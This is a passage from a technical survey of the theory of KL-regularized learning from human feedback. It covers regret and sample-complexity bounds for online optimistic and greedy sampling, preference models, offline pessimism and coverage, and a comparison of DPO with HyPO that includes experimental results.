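A rough calculation explains the threshold. If the learner spreads T ratings evenly over K answers, each estimated reward is off by about √(K/T). The KL penalty keeps the loss to about η times the square of this error, or ηK/T. Even without using the penalty, we can bound the loss by about √(K/T). The two bounds are equal when T = η²K, so a run starts at the slow rate and switches to the fast one after about η²K ratings. With 100 answers, this takes 2,500 ratings at η = 5 and 1,000,000 at η = 100.

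The proof of the fast bound has to control

S = Σ E_π_t[1/N(a)], summed over rounds,

because the squared bonus is proportional to log(TK)/N(a). The corresponding sum over the answers that the policy actually gave is easy to bound. An answer with n ratings contributes about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to log n, so all K answers contribute at most about K log T. The difference between this sum and S is sampling luck, which averages to zero. But a guarantee that holds with high probability has to limit the luck in a single run. The standard tool, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, uses only the fact that each term is at most 1. It allows the luck to reach about √T, far more than the logarithm.

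Freedman's inequality gives a tighter limit because it uses the variance of the terms. The total variance is at most S, so the luck should be only about √S. But the inequality requires a cap on the variance in advance, and S is unknown. Ji and colleagues get around this by "peeling", which means applying the inequality separately with caps of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to T. A million rounds need only about 20 caps, so the chance that any of the 20 inequalities fails remains small. One of the caps is within a factor of two of the actual S. Hence S is at most about K log T + √S, which is possible only if S is of order K log T. Multiplying by η and the logarithm from the bonus gives ηK log²T.

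### Why no algorithm does much better

Ji and colleagues prove lower bounds of order ηK log(T/(η²K)) in the fast regime and √(KT) in the slow one, apart from a factor of log K close to the threshold. The slow case uses a standard construction from bandit theory that hides one good answer among K. This construction is too weak under a strong penalty, because any near-optimal policy then gives each answer only about 1/K of the time, so failing to find the good one adds very little regret.

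In their harder problem, half of the answers have rewards slightly above or below 1/2, and the learner has to work out which for each one. After t rounds, gaps of about √(K/t) are still too small to detect reliably. The mistakes on all these answers add up to a loss of about ηK/t in round t, and summing over rounds produces the logarithm. The hardest gap shrinks as t grows, but the rewards in a single problem are fixed, so Ji and colleagues draw them uniformly from an interval, which contains hard-to-distinguish pairs at every scale.

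The upper and lower bounds in the fast regime still differ by a factor of log T. Ji and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from requiring the upper bound to hold with high probability instead of on average.

They also simulated KL-UCB with four answers for a million rounds, varying the reward gap and recording the worst regret for each η. Without a penalty, regret grew as √T after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, more so for smaller η.

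### From regret to sample size

Setting the average loss ηK/T equal to ε gives T = ηK/ε. This applies while η ≤ √(T/K), and substituting T turns the condition into η ≤ 1/ε. Above that point √(K/T) = ε gives T = K/ε². For K = 100, the formulas give the following numbers of ratings, without constants and logarithms:

| η | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
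| 20 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Ji and colleagues' proof shows that at least order ηK/ε ratings are necessary in the fast regime, because it bounds both the regret and how good the final policy can be. A lower bound on regret alone wouldn't be enough, since a learner might explore badly for a long time and still end with a good policy.

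The constants strongly affect what the theorem guarantees. With the proof's constants and δ = 0.01, the fast and slow bounds are both roughly two billion ratings at η = 5 and ε = 0.01, so the fast rate guarantees no saving there. At ε = 0.001, the fast bound is about 25 billion ratings and the slow one about 190 billion.

Simulations of a related problem suggest that such constants are far too pessimistic. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies multi-step decisions in which the learner can test any choice in any situation. The learner knows the rewards but not how its choices lead from one situation to the next. For K pairs of situation and choice and an effective horizon of H steps, it needs on the order of ηKH³/ε tests when η is below 1/ε and KH³/ε² when η is above it. The lower bound matches when ε is small enough. In simulations with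 H = 40, the average loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the formula without constants, for 100 to 30 million tests per pair.

### Regularized and raw reward

The fast rate applies to the regularized objective J. Ji and colleagues point out that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on J may not have the lowest possible regret on reward alone. For example, suppose one of 100 answers has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and π0 gives each answer equally often. At η = 5, π* gives the good answer 60% of the time, so even a learner that plays π* exactly loses an average of 0.4 in raw reward per round, or 20,000 over 50,000 rounds. At η = 1, π* gives the good answer less than 3% of the time.

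Raising η closes this gap but, as in maximum entropy exploration, also removes the fast rate. The raw reward of π* is within log(1/π0(a))/η of the maximum, where a is the best answer. With 100 equally likely answers, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes an η of about 460. This is well above the crossover at 100, so the number of ratings is again K/ε², or about a million. Liu makes the same point for decisions with several steps. If π0 rarely gives the best answer, η has to be larger still.

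A developer who wants the model to stay near π0 for its own sake therefore needs fewer labels, but these results do not improve on 1/ε² for a developer who uses the penalty only to find the highest-reward answer.

### Ratings and comparisons

Both KL-UCB analyses assume that each answer receives a numerical rating. Zhao and colleagues justify this by pointing to reasoning models, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. They expect the results to extend to comparisons but do not prove it.

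Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, supply a proof for the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1. Their optimistic algorithm, BT-UCB, has regret of at most order

min(ηd, √(dT)),

up to logarithms, including log N. Here d is the eluder dimension for differences in reward. Regret counts only one of the two answers in each pair. They also prove a bound of the same form for the general preference model.

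The upper bound for comparisons therefore has the same two regimes, with the crossover again near η = 1/ε. But when the answers are unrelated, log N and d are both about K, so the bound becomes about ηK²/ε comparisons. In the example with η = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is 5,000,000 comparisons, compared with 50,000 ratings. The extra factor of K may well be an artifact of the proof, since Ji and colleagues removed the same factor for ratings. Going below ηK/ε looks unlikely, because in their hard problem a comparison gives at most a constant factor more information about a small difference in reward than a rating does, so the lower-bound argument should carry over.

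## Greedy sampling: fast rates without an exploration bonus

Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that greedy sampling, which uses the current reward estimate without KL-UCB's computationally demanding bonus, still has regret that grows only as log T. However, its regret bound includes a factor exponential in η, whereas the KL-UCB bound is linear in η.

### The algorithm

The first policy is π0. Each round then has three steps:

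1. Draw a prompt, sample one answer from the current policy and the other from π0, and collect a label.
2. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Make the next policy the Gibbs policy of r̂.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner can fail badly. Suppose two slot machines each pay 0 or 1, and the better one pays nothing on its first pull. Once the other machine has paid out, a learner that always plays the machine with the higher average never tries the better machine again. Under a KL penalty, the policy stays random, so the learner keeps returning to answers it has underrated. The analysis depends on how often it does so.

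### Why no answer disappears

For any reward estimate r̂ between 0 and 1, the Gibbs formula gives

π(a)/π0(a) = exp(η · r̂(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(b) · exp(η · r̂(b)).

The numerator lies between 1 and e^η. Z is an average of numbers in that range, so it lies there too. The ratio is therefore smallest when the numerator is 1 and Z is e^η, and largest when the numerator is e^η and Z is 1:

e^(−η) ≤ π(a)/π0(a) ≤ e^η.

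The optimal policy π* is the Gibbs policy of the true reward, so it obeys the same limits. The upper limit means that π* can't often give answers that π0 almost never gives. The lower limit means that the learner never stops giving an answer that π0 gives, however wrong its reward estimate is. If π0 gives an answer 10% of the time, the learner gives it at least 3.7% of the time at η = 1 and 0.07% at η = 5. At η = 10, the guaranteed minimum is only about once in 220,000 answers.

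Two Gibbs policies can differ from each other by more, but by at most a factor of e^(2η). They approach this limit when one estimate gives a rare answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, and the other estimate does the reverse.

### From bounded ratios to logarithmic regret

The proof starts from the squared-error inequality of the two-stage analysis, which limits the loss in J to η times the mean squared error of r̂. This mean is taken over answers from π_f, the Gibbs policy of some reward function f between r and r̂. Wu and colleagues first subtract from r̂ its average error on π0's answers, which doesn't change the Gibbs policy. The remaining error is in the estimated gap between an answer's reward and the average reward of π0's answers. Each label compares an answer from the current policy with one from π0, so it provides evidence about this gap.

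The labelled answers come from π_t, while the inequality involves π_f. Both are Gibbs policies, so replacing one with the other costs at most a factor of e^(2η). KL-UCB avoids this factor because its bonus makes every error an overestimate. The remaining steps are the same as for KL-UCB, and they give

Regret(T) ≤ 4η · e^(2η+1) · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension, N the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed chance of failure. (The theorem in the main text has a factor of e^η, but the proof gives ηe^(2η).)

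Wang and colleagues later showed that the bound doesn't need the eluder dimension. By round t, the learner has collected labels under t − 1 earlier policies. Summed over those policies, the mean squared error of r̂ is at most of order log(NT/δ), so the average per policy is about log(NT/δ)/(t − 1). All of them are Gibbs policies, so π_f gives no answer more than e^(2η) times as often as any of them did. The error under π_f is therefore at most e^(2η) times this average. Adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds produces a logarithm, and regret is of order

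η · e^(2η) · log T · log(NT/δ).

Every earlier policy gave each answer with at least some minimum probability, so the proof doesn't have to account for the long sequence of surprises whose length the eluder dimension measures.

The bound still depends on the size of the reward class through log N. Removing the eluder dimension lowers the bound from order d² to order d for a reward built from d features, and from order K² to order K for K unrelated answers. With K = 100, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy bound is about 74,000 comparisons, against 1,000,000 for the optimistic BT-UCB. At η = 5, the greedy bound is the larger one, at 1.1 billion comparisons against 5 million for BT-UCB.

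### Preferences that go in circles

Greedy sampling also works for the general preference model, which allows any probabilities P(a beats b) as long as P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) add up to 1. Preferences can therefore form a cycle. For example, labellers might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time.

Without rewards, "best policy" needs a new definition. Theorists use a game between two policies, each trying to produce the answer that the labeller prefers:

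J(π1, π2) = P(π1 beats π2) − (1/η) · KL(π1 ‖ π0) + (1/η) · KL(π2 ‖ π0).

The first player maximizes this value and the second minimizes it, so both pay a penalty for moving away from π0. The target is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy π* there, and the value is 1/2. The equilibrium satisfies

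π*(a) ∝ π0(a) · exp(η · P(a beats π*)),

which is the Gibbs formula with the answer's win rate against π* in place of its reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the limits on π*(a)/π0(a) still hold.

In the example with A, B and C, suppose that π0 gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. At η = 5, the equilibrium gives A about 49%, B 17% and C 34%. C gains because it usually beats A, the most common answer. It doesn't take over completely, because B usually beats C.

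The suboptimality of a policy π is 1/2 minus the lowest value of J(π, π2) over all opponents π2. It measures how far π falls below an even game against its worst-case opponent, with penalties included.

For this model, greedy sampling fits a preference function to the labels and plays its equilibrium against π0. The equilibrium has no closed form, so in their simulations Wu and colleagues apply the equation above repeatedly until the policy stops changing, which takes computation but no additional labels.

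Ye, Xiong and colleagues studied the same game in 2024, using optimism. Their method needed about 1/ε² comparisons, which Wu and colleagues translate into regret of order √T. Greedy sampling lowers the regret bound to order log T, the first logarithmic bound for the general preference model. However, the bound is d · log(NT/δ) times a very large factor that grows as η³e^(9η), where d and N now refer to the class of preference functions. At η = 1, the factor is already about 130,000, compared with 80 for Bradley–Terry rewards.

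The extra exponentials arise because an error in the estimated preferences affects the learner's policy, and the opponent that best exploits this policy differs from the one the learner expects. Wu and colleagues bound the resulting difference through several changes of policy, each of which adds a factor.

Wang and colleagues use the structure of the game more directly. Let π̂ be the learned policy and π̃ the opponent's best response to it. The suboptimality, L, equals exactly (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π̃), so a small loss forces the two policies to be close. L is also at most the difference between the two policies multiplied by the error in the estimated win rates. Together these facts give

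L ≤ √(2η · e^η · L) · √M,

where M is the mean squared error in the estimated preferences. Dividing by √L and squaring gives L ≤ 2ηe^η · M. The average in M is over one answer from the current policy and one from π0, which is how the learner collects its labels. Regret is therefore of order ηe^η · d · log(NT/δ). A second bound replaces d with log T but raises the exponential factor to e^(3η).

### Other preference models and penalties

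Some later work avoids the exponential by assuming that the data are diverse. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each answer by a vector φ of d known features, and set

P(a1 beats a2) = σ(φ(a1)ᵀ Θ φ(a2)).

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it flips every sign, so swapping the two answers turns a probability p into 1 − p. Preferences can be cyclic even with only two features. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

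Their loss bound again involves the squared estimation error, but its proof doesn't use the Gibbs formula. The proof requires only that the penalty be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic function. KL divergence and many alternatives have this property.

Greedy sampling then takes its second answer from an exploration policy instead of π0. The features of this policy's answers must vary in every direction, and a number C_min measures the variation in the weakest direction. Regret is at most of order

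min( η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min, d² · √(T/C_min) ),

up to further logarithms in the second term. The first term is linear in η, and the second takes over when the penalty is weak.

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could get diverse answers by sampling at several temperatures or from several models. But 1/C_min is at least d, so the first term is at least of order ηd⁵. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Wang and colleagues' bounds for general preferences are smaller when e^η is below d, which means an η below about 7 when d = 1,000 features.

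When Θ has low rank, a simpler method can need fewer labels. It collects all its labels from the exploration policy, fits Θ once and then keeps the resulting policy. If Θ has rank 2r, the policy's suboptimality after n labels is of order ηr/(C_min⁴ · n), up to logarithms, once n is large enough. Lee and colleagues report regret of order √T for this method, because the exploratory rounds incur high regret. If a developer cares only about the final policy, the number of labels needed to reach suboptimality ε still grows as 1/ε, and none of the labels depends on earlier ones.

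Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, keep Bradley–Terry rewards and change the penalty. An f-divergence is the average of f(π(a)/π0(a)) over π0's answers, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x · log x gives the KL penalty. For suitable f, the best policy is

π*(a) = π0(a) · h(η · (r(a) − λ)),

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one.

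An optimistic algorithm has logarithmic regret for all these penalties. The bound has a constant that depends on f. This constant is 1 for KL, smaller for a mixture of KL and chi-squared divergence, and at least 1 for forward KL, which measures the divergence from π0 to π instead of from π to π0.

A second algorithm has no exploration bonus. It samples answers in proportion to π0 times the derivative of h, which favours answers whose probabilities would change most if the reward estimate were slightly wrong. For KL, h is exponential and therefore proportional to its own derivative, so this rule is the same as sampling from the current Gibbs policy. Greedy sampling with KL therefore already concentrates on the answers where errors matter most. To guard against bad early estimates, slightly more than half the time the algorithm instead compares an answer from a policy that leans further towards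 high estimated rewards with one from a policy that leans less towards them.

With a KL penalty, this algorithm's suboptimality eventually falls to order ηp/T, where p is the number of parameters in the reward model. This bound has no factor exponential in η, but it holds only as T goes to infinity, so it doesn't show how many labels the learner needs before this rate applies.

### How much the exponential matters

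The value of η depends on how strongly a developer penalizes drift. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a KL coefficient of 0.1 means η = 10, and a coefficient of 0.01 means η = 100. At η = 10, the factor e^(2η) is about 485 million.

At such values the guarantee is weaker than a trivial bound for any realistic number of labels. The loss per round is the policy's average log-ratio to π* divided by η. For a Gibbs policy that log-ratio is at most 2η, so the loss is at most 2 per round and total regret is at most 2T. At η = 10, Wu and colleagues' Bradley–Terry bound is above 50 billion even if d · log(NT/δ) is only 1, so it can't improve on 2T until T is above 26 billion.

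Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with optimism through their regret bounds. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the smaller bound when e^(2η) · log T is below the eluder dimension. With log T = 10, or about 22,000 rounds, the eluder dimension has to be larger than the following values:

| η | Eluder dimension above which the greedy bound is smaller |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74 |
| 2.3 | 1,000 |
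| 5 | 220,000 |
| 10 | 4.9 billion |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁸⁷ |

For a reward built from a few thousand features, the eluder dimension is also a few thousand, so greedy sampling has the better bound only for η up to about 3.

Lee and colleagues criticize Wu and colleagues' bound for general preferences because it grows exponentially with η and gives no meaningful guarantee as η goes to infinity, where regret should settle at the usual √T rate. This is a fair criticism of the bound, but a large upper bound doesn't prove that the algorithm performs badly. Wu and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether the exponential factors are necessary.

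In their simulations, greedy sampling did almost as well as optimism. With six possible answers, rewards built from five-dimensional features, and η = 1, regret grew at a very similar rate with and without a bonus, and ended slightly higher for greedy sampling. The result was similar for general preferences, where a small tournament between sampled answers stood in for optimism. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3. In the f-divergence paper, which used a different penalty and ten possible answers, greedy sampling was again competitive, although the paper's derivative-based method did better.

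Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of η, from 0.5 to 2,000, with numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Their problem had three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions, and each run lasted 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB at small and moderate η, but KL-UCB had lower regret once η was large enough.

The two sets of simulations give different results for small η, where Wu and colleagues found that optimism did slightly better. The size of the bonus may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues multiplied their uncertainty measure by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the theoretical formula with δ = 0.05 would multiply it by about 15 in Wang and colleagues' problem. An oversized bonus wastes samples on answers that the learner already understands.

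With ratings, greedy sampling's total loss can grow exponentially with η. Suppose that π0 gives answer A 1% of the time and answer B otherwise, and that each rating is 0 or 1. The true rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, and η = 20. There is a 10% chance that A's first rating is 0. If the learner has by then estimated B correctly, it next gives A only about once in 2 million answers. Until it gives A again, it loses about 0.17 per round, since π* gives A 97% of the time.

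With comparisons, the same mistake is much less serious. The second answer always comes from π0, so A appears in about one comparison in 100 regardless of the current estimate. These comparisons soon show that A usually beats B.

This steady supply of labels on π0's answers suggests a better bound for comparisons. As in the first stage of the two-stage method, about η²D² · log N labels bring every reward error below 1/η, where D² is the coverage coefficient. From then on, the current policy, π_f and π* all agree to within a constant factor, so replacing π_t with π_f no longer costs e^(2η). The final policy should therefore need about

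(η²D² + η/ε) · log N

labels, as in the two-stage method.

Unlike the exponential bounds, this calculation also shows a benefit from the online answers. If both answers came from π0, replacing π0 with π_f would introduce a factor of at most e^η, so about ηe^η · log N/ε labels would be enough. That is fewer than the greedy bound of ηe^(2η) · log N/ε, even though the learner never uses its own answers. The bounds that use D² reverse this order, as they did for the two-stage method. With η = 10, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, and leaving out constants and log N, they give 10 million labels from π0 alone and about 110,000 with greedy sampling. The exponential bound for greedy sampling is about 5 trillion, though it can still be smaller than the D² bound when D² is very large.

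## Offline learning with pessimism: what a fixed dataset must cover

Labels on π0's answers alone can also give a 1/ε rate, but the bounds so far multiply it by e^η or by the coverage coefficient D². Both factors allow for large errors on answers that the best policy may rarely give. An offline learner can avoid both factors by using pessimism, the opposite of optimism. It subtracts from each estimated reward a penalty proportional to the estimate's uncertainty.

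### Subtracting the uncertainty

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, combine pessimism with the KL penalty. Their algorithm, KL-PCB (for "pessimistic contextual bandits"), starts from a fixed set of π0's answers with numerical ratings:

1. Fit a reward function r̂ to the ratings by least squares.
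2. Work out a penalty b for each possible answer, large enough to exceed the error in r̂ with high probability.
3. Output the policy proportional to π0 · exp(η · (r̂ − b)).

When the answers have unrelated rewards, r̂ is the average rating of each answer. For this case, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses the penalty √(4 log(2SA/δ)/N). Here S is the number of prompts, A the number of answers to each, N the number of ratings of the answer in question, and δ the allowed chance of failure. With one prompt, 100 answers and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.58 after 100 ratings and 0.06 after 10,000. For a general class of reward functions, the penalty is proportional to the square root of the ratio that defines D². KL-PCB computes this ratio separately for each answer, and D² is its largest value.

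The benefit comes from the squared-error inequality, which limits the loss in J to η times a mean squared error. In the two-stage analysis, that mean was over answers from π_f, an unknown policy between π* and the learned one. If r̂ − b is at most the true reward r for every answer, π* can take the place of π_f:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η · E_π*[(r − r̂ + b)²].

The proof follows the path from r to r̂ − b. Each answer's reward falls along this path in proportion to how much r̂ − b underestimates it, which shifts the policy away from the answers with the largest errors. The mean squared error therefore shrinks from its largest value at the start, where the policy is π*. Under optimism, the error was largest at the end, where the policy is the learner's own and an online learner can collect ratings from it. An offline learner can't do this, but its data may happen to cover π*.

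The example from the analysis of optimism, where π0 gives answer A 1% of the time and η = 5, gives the opposite result here. If the learner underestimates A's reward by 1, it loses 0.17 in J, and the right-hand side is 3.0, so the inequality holds. If it overestimates the reward by 1, it loses 0.42, and the right-hand side is only 0.05, so the inequality fails. Later ratings would correct the overestimate online, but an offline learner gets no new ratings, so it uses pessimism to prevent the error.

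Since r exceeds r̂ − b by at most 2b, the loss is at most 4η times the average of b² over π*'s answers. For a class of N reward functions, this gives a sample complexity of order

η · D²_π* · log N / ε,

where D²_π* is the average over π*'s answers of the ratio that defines D². Zhao and colleagues prove a similar bound for Bradley–Terry comparisons, using a version of D²_π* that ignores a constant for each prompt.

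The average can be small even when π0 almost never gives the best answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first answer has only the first feature, the second has only the second, and the third has both. Ratings of the first two answers are enough to estimate the third's reward, so D²_π* is at most 12 however rare the third answer is.

Pessimism matters most when some answers have few ratings. A learner without pessimism matches the pessimistic bound up to a constant factor once every reward error is below 1/η, but getting errors that small takes about η²D² · log N ratings, as in the two-stage method. When D² is very large, no real dataset has that many. Pessimism removes the need for accurate estimates on answers that are rare in the dataset, as long as π* rarely gives them too.

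Computing the penalty is also the main practical difficulty. When the reward is built from known features, a learner can compute the penalty from the features of the rated answers. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues point only to heuristics.

### Why the data must cover the best policy

All-policy coverage means the data represent every policy the learner might consider, while single-policy coverage requires them to represent only π*. KL-PCB achieves the 1/ε rate with single-policy coverage. Zhao and colleagues also prove that every offline method needs at least this much coverage.

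Their hard case again has M equally likely prompts with two answers each. π0 gives the first answer with probability 1/C and the second answer otherwise. The second answer's reward is lower than the first's by just enough that π* gives both about equally often. For each prompt, the first answer's reward is either 0.5 + δ or 0.5 − δ, and the learner has to find out which.

For example, with C = 20 and η = 12, the second answer has a reward of about 0.25. The first answer then makes up about half of π*'s answers but only 5% of the data. As in the two-stage lower bound, the learner needs about η/ε ratings of the first answer, and so C times as many ratings overall, for each of the M prompts. Since log N is of order M, the lower bound is of order

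min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · C* · log N

for values of C* between 2 and e^(η/4). Coverage therefore has to multiply the 1/ε term. In the hard case for the two-stage method, π0 gave both answers equally often, so online data couldn't help. Here they could, because an online learner soon gives the first answer about half the time and avoids most of the factor C.

This settles which policy the data must cover, but the two bounds measure coverage differently. The upper bound depends on D²_π* and the lower bound on C*, and neither quantity bounds the other in general. The two-feature example doesn't contradict the lower bound, which implies only that some problems with a given C* are hard.

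In simulations with two answers, Zhao and colleagues found that KL-PCB's suboptimality fell roughly as 1/n. They also tried 100 answers with 20 features under three versions of π0, two of which favoured low-reward answers. The gap between the curves for better and worse coverage stayed steady as the dataset grew. In a test on MNIST, where the prompts are images of handwritten digits and the answers are the ten digits, uneven coverage hurt performance at first, but the gap closed with more data.

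### Offline and online counts for separate answers

When all the answers have unrelated rewards, the general offline bound is too large for the same reason as the general online one. Both D²_π* and log N grow with the number of answers, so the bound is of order ηS²A²C*/ε. Ji and colleagues remove a factor of SA and identify two regimes for n ratings:

- If η ≤ √(n/(SAC*)), KL-PCB's suboptimality is at most of order ηSAC*/n.
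- If η ≥ √(n/(SAC*)), it is at most of order √(SAC*/n).

The first bound follows directly from the penalty. Its square is proportional to 1/N, and an answer a to prompt x receives about n · ρ(x) · π0(a|x) ratings, where ρ(x) is the prompt's frequency. Averaging the squared penalty over π*'s answers multiplies each term by ρ(x) · π*(a|x). The prompt frequencies cancel, because a rare prompt has few ratings but also matters little. What remains is

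(η/n) · Σ π*(a|x)/π0(a|x), summed over prompts and answers,

and each of the SA ratios is at most C*.

Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both regimes, up to logarithmic factors. When the penalty is strong, their hard case resembles the online one in having many answers whose rewards are slightly above or below 1/2.

With a weak penalty, the usual construction has one best answer among A. If π0 gives all answers equally often, the best one appears on average once in A samples, so C* is about A and the bound is only √(C*/n), without a further factor of A. Ji and colleagues instead let a third of the answers tie for best. Even a very weak KL penalty makes π* spread its probability over the tied answers in proportion to π0. C* is then only 3, but the learner still has to sort A answers into good and bad, which leads to an error of about √(A/n). They then reduce the share of π0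 that goes to these answers, which worsens coverage and adds the factor C*.

Offline learning needs about ηSAC*/ε ratings when η is below 1/ε and about SAC*/ε² when η is above it. For one prompt and η below 1/ε, online learning needed about ηA/ε ratings, so offline learning needs C* times as many. The next table compares the two for 100 answers, η = 5 and C* = 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

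| Setting | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with optimism | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Offline, with pessimism, worst case for C* = 20 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Offline, without pessimism, using only the limit e^η | 7,400,000 | 74,000,000 |
| Offline, with pessimism, when π0 gives all answers equally often | 50,000 | 500,000 |

To see where the factor of 20 comes from, suppose π0 gives one common answer 97.5% of the time and 99 rare answers equally often in the remaining 2.5%. The common answer has reward 0.27, and the rare ones have rewards close to 1. At η = 5, π* gives the rare answers half the time in total, which is 20 times as often as π0 does, so C* is 20. In the offline data, about one rating in 4,000 goes to each rare answer, so a million ratings include about 250 of each. An online learner whose policy is close to π* gives each rare answer about once in 200 answers,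 so it collects 250 ratings of each from about 50,000 ratings.

Ji and colleagues prove their lower bound for the fast regime only when C* is at most e^(η/4), which for C* = 20 requires η to be at least about 12. At η = 5, the million is therefore only an upper bound, although this example suggests that it is about right.

The last row of the table shows that C* alone can exaggerate the advantage of online data. If π0 gives all 100 answers equally often, each ratio π*/π0 is 100 times π*, so the ratios sum to 100 whatever the rewards are. The offline bound then equals the online one, even if one answer is much better than the rest and C* is 60. Online data help when π0 rarely gives a large share of the answers that π* gives often.

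The KL penalty also limits online learning's advantage. Since C* is at most e^η, offline learning needs at most 2.7 times as many ratings as online learning at η = 1, and at most 148 times as many at η = 5. The fast rate starts later offline. For one prompt, it starts after about η²AC* ratings, which is 50,000 in this example, compared with 2,500 online.

Both counts assume numerical ratings. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues shows that the number of comparisons needed offline also includes a factor of C*, but neither analysis establishes exactly how the number of comparisons depends on the number of answers.

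### Where DPO and RLHF apply the penalty

Neither DPO nor ordinary reward-model RLHF subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Both rely on the KL penalty to keep the model near answers that the data cover. Song and colleagues show that this penalty constrains the model less in DPO, because DPO doesn't use the model's own generations during training.

Their counterexample has three answers, and π0 gives only the first two. Suppose a policy's implied rewards, as DPO defines them, are too low by 0.1 for both. At η = 1, the policy then gives each of them e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 times as often as π* does. The probabilities must sum to one, so the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. Since π0 never gives that answer, the KL divergence from π0 is infinite and J is minus infinity.

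More labels can't solve this problem. Both implied rewards are too low by the same amount, so the policy still predicts the labeller's preferences between the first two answers exactly and minimizes the DPO loss as well as π* does.

A real language model assigns every sequence of tokens a positive probability, so the divergence would be finite but could be large. If π0 gave the third answer probability 10⁻³⁰, the policy's suboptimality would be about 6, even though the best and worst rewards might differ by only 1. Whether DPO finds such a policy in practice depends on how the network generalizes from the labelled answers to the rest.

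Song and colleagues prove that DPO succeeds under global coverage. DPO's suboptimality is then at most of order C_GL (the global coverage bound) times the root mean squared error of its implied rewards on π0's answers.

Reward-model RLHF needs only the local version of coverage. Its second stage maximizes estimated reward minus a KL penalty, which it measures on fresh, unlabelled answers from the model. The resulting policy therefore scores at least as well as π0 on this objective. If all estimated rewards lie between −R and R, the policy can gain at most 2R in estimated reward over π0, so its penalty is also at most 2R. This limits its KL divergence from π0 to 2ηR, so π0 needs to cover only policies within that distance.

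The argument depends on the limit R. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if a reward model could give the third answer an unlimited reward. Developers routinely clip reward models but not DPO's implied rewards, so the comparison is between RLHF with bounded rewards and DPO with unbounded ones.

Local coverage is also a much stronger requirement than covering π* alone. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF, because a KL penalty is too weak to act as pessimism. Both of their guarantees use the older analysis, which gives 1/ε² rates.

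Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds to DPO an explicit penalty on the KL divergence from π0. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs and estimates the divergence from new answers sampled from the current model. The new answers need no labels, and the method needs no reward model.

They compared the two methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia language model with GPT-4 as the judge, and on general chat, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench are automated tests of chat quality.

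| Model and measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, win rate on summaries | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, KL divergence from π0 | 45 | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B, win rate on summaries | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, KL divergence from π0 | 69 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The reduction in KL divergence is large and consistent. The evidence on quality is weaker. The summary results average only three runs, and the smaller model's win rate varied by about 2.5 percentage points between runs. On MT-Bench, HyPO only matched the untrained Llama model's score of 8.10, while DPO scored lower. HyPO's win rates on summaries were also below PPO's. Even so, the experiments suggest that part of the benefit of online sampling requires no new labels.

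Coverage may also explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers in its training data. Song and colleagues point out that this can be correct. Suppose π0 gives three answers equally often, their features lie along a line, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the labels compare only the first two, a linear reward model can still infer that the third is best. At η = 1, π* gives the three answers 19%, 31% and 51% of the time, so both labelled answers become less likely than under π0. But both can also become less likely when the model extrapolates wrongly and moves probability to a bad answer that the labels don't cover.

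### Changing the penalty

The choice of penalty affects how much coverage an offline learner needs. The forward KL divergence, KL(π0 ‖ π), averages the log-ratio over π0's answers instead of the learned policy's. It strongly discourages abandoning answers that π0 gives, but does little to keep a rare answer from becoming common. Suppose answer A has reward 1, answer B has reward 0, and η = 5. The best policy under this penalty gives A about 80% of the time, whether π0 gives it 1% of the time or once in a million answers. In the second case, C* is about 800,000. Under the ordinary KL penalty, C* could not exceed 148 in the same example.

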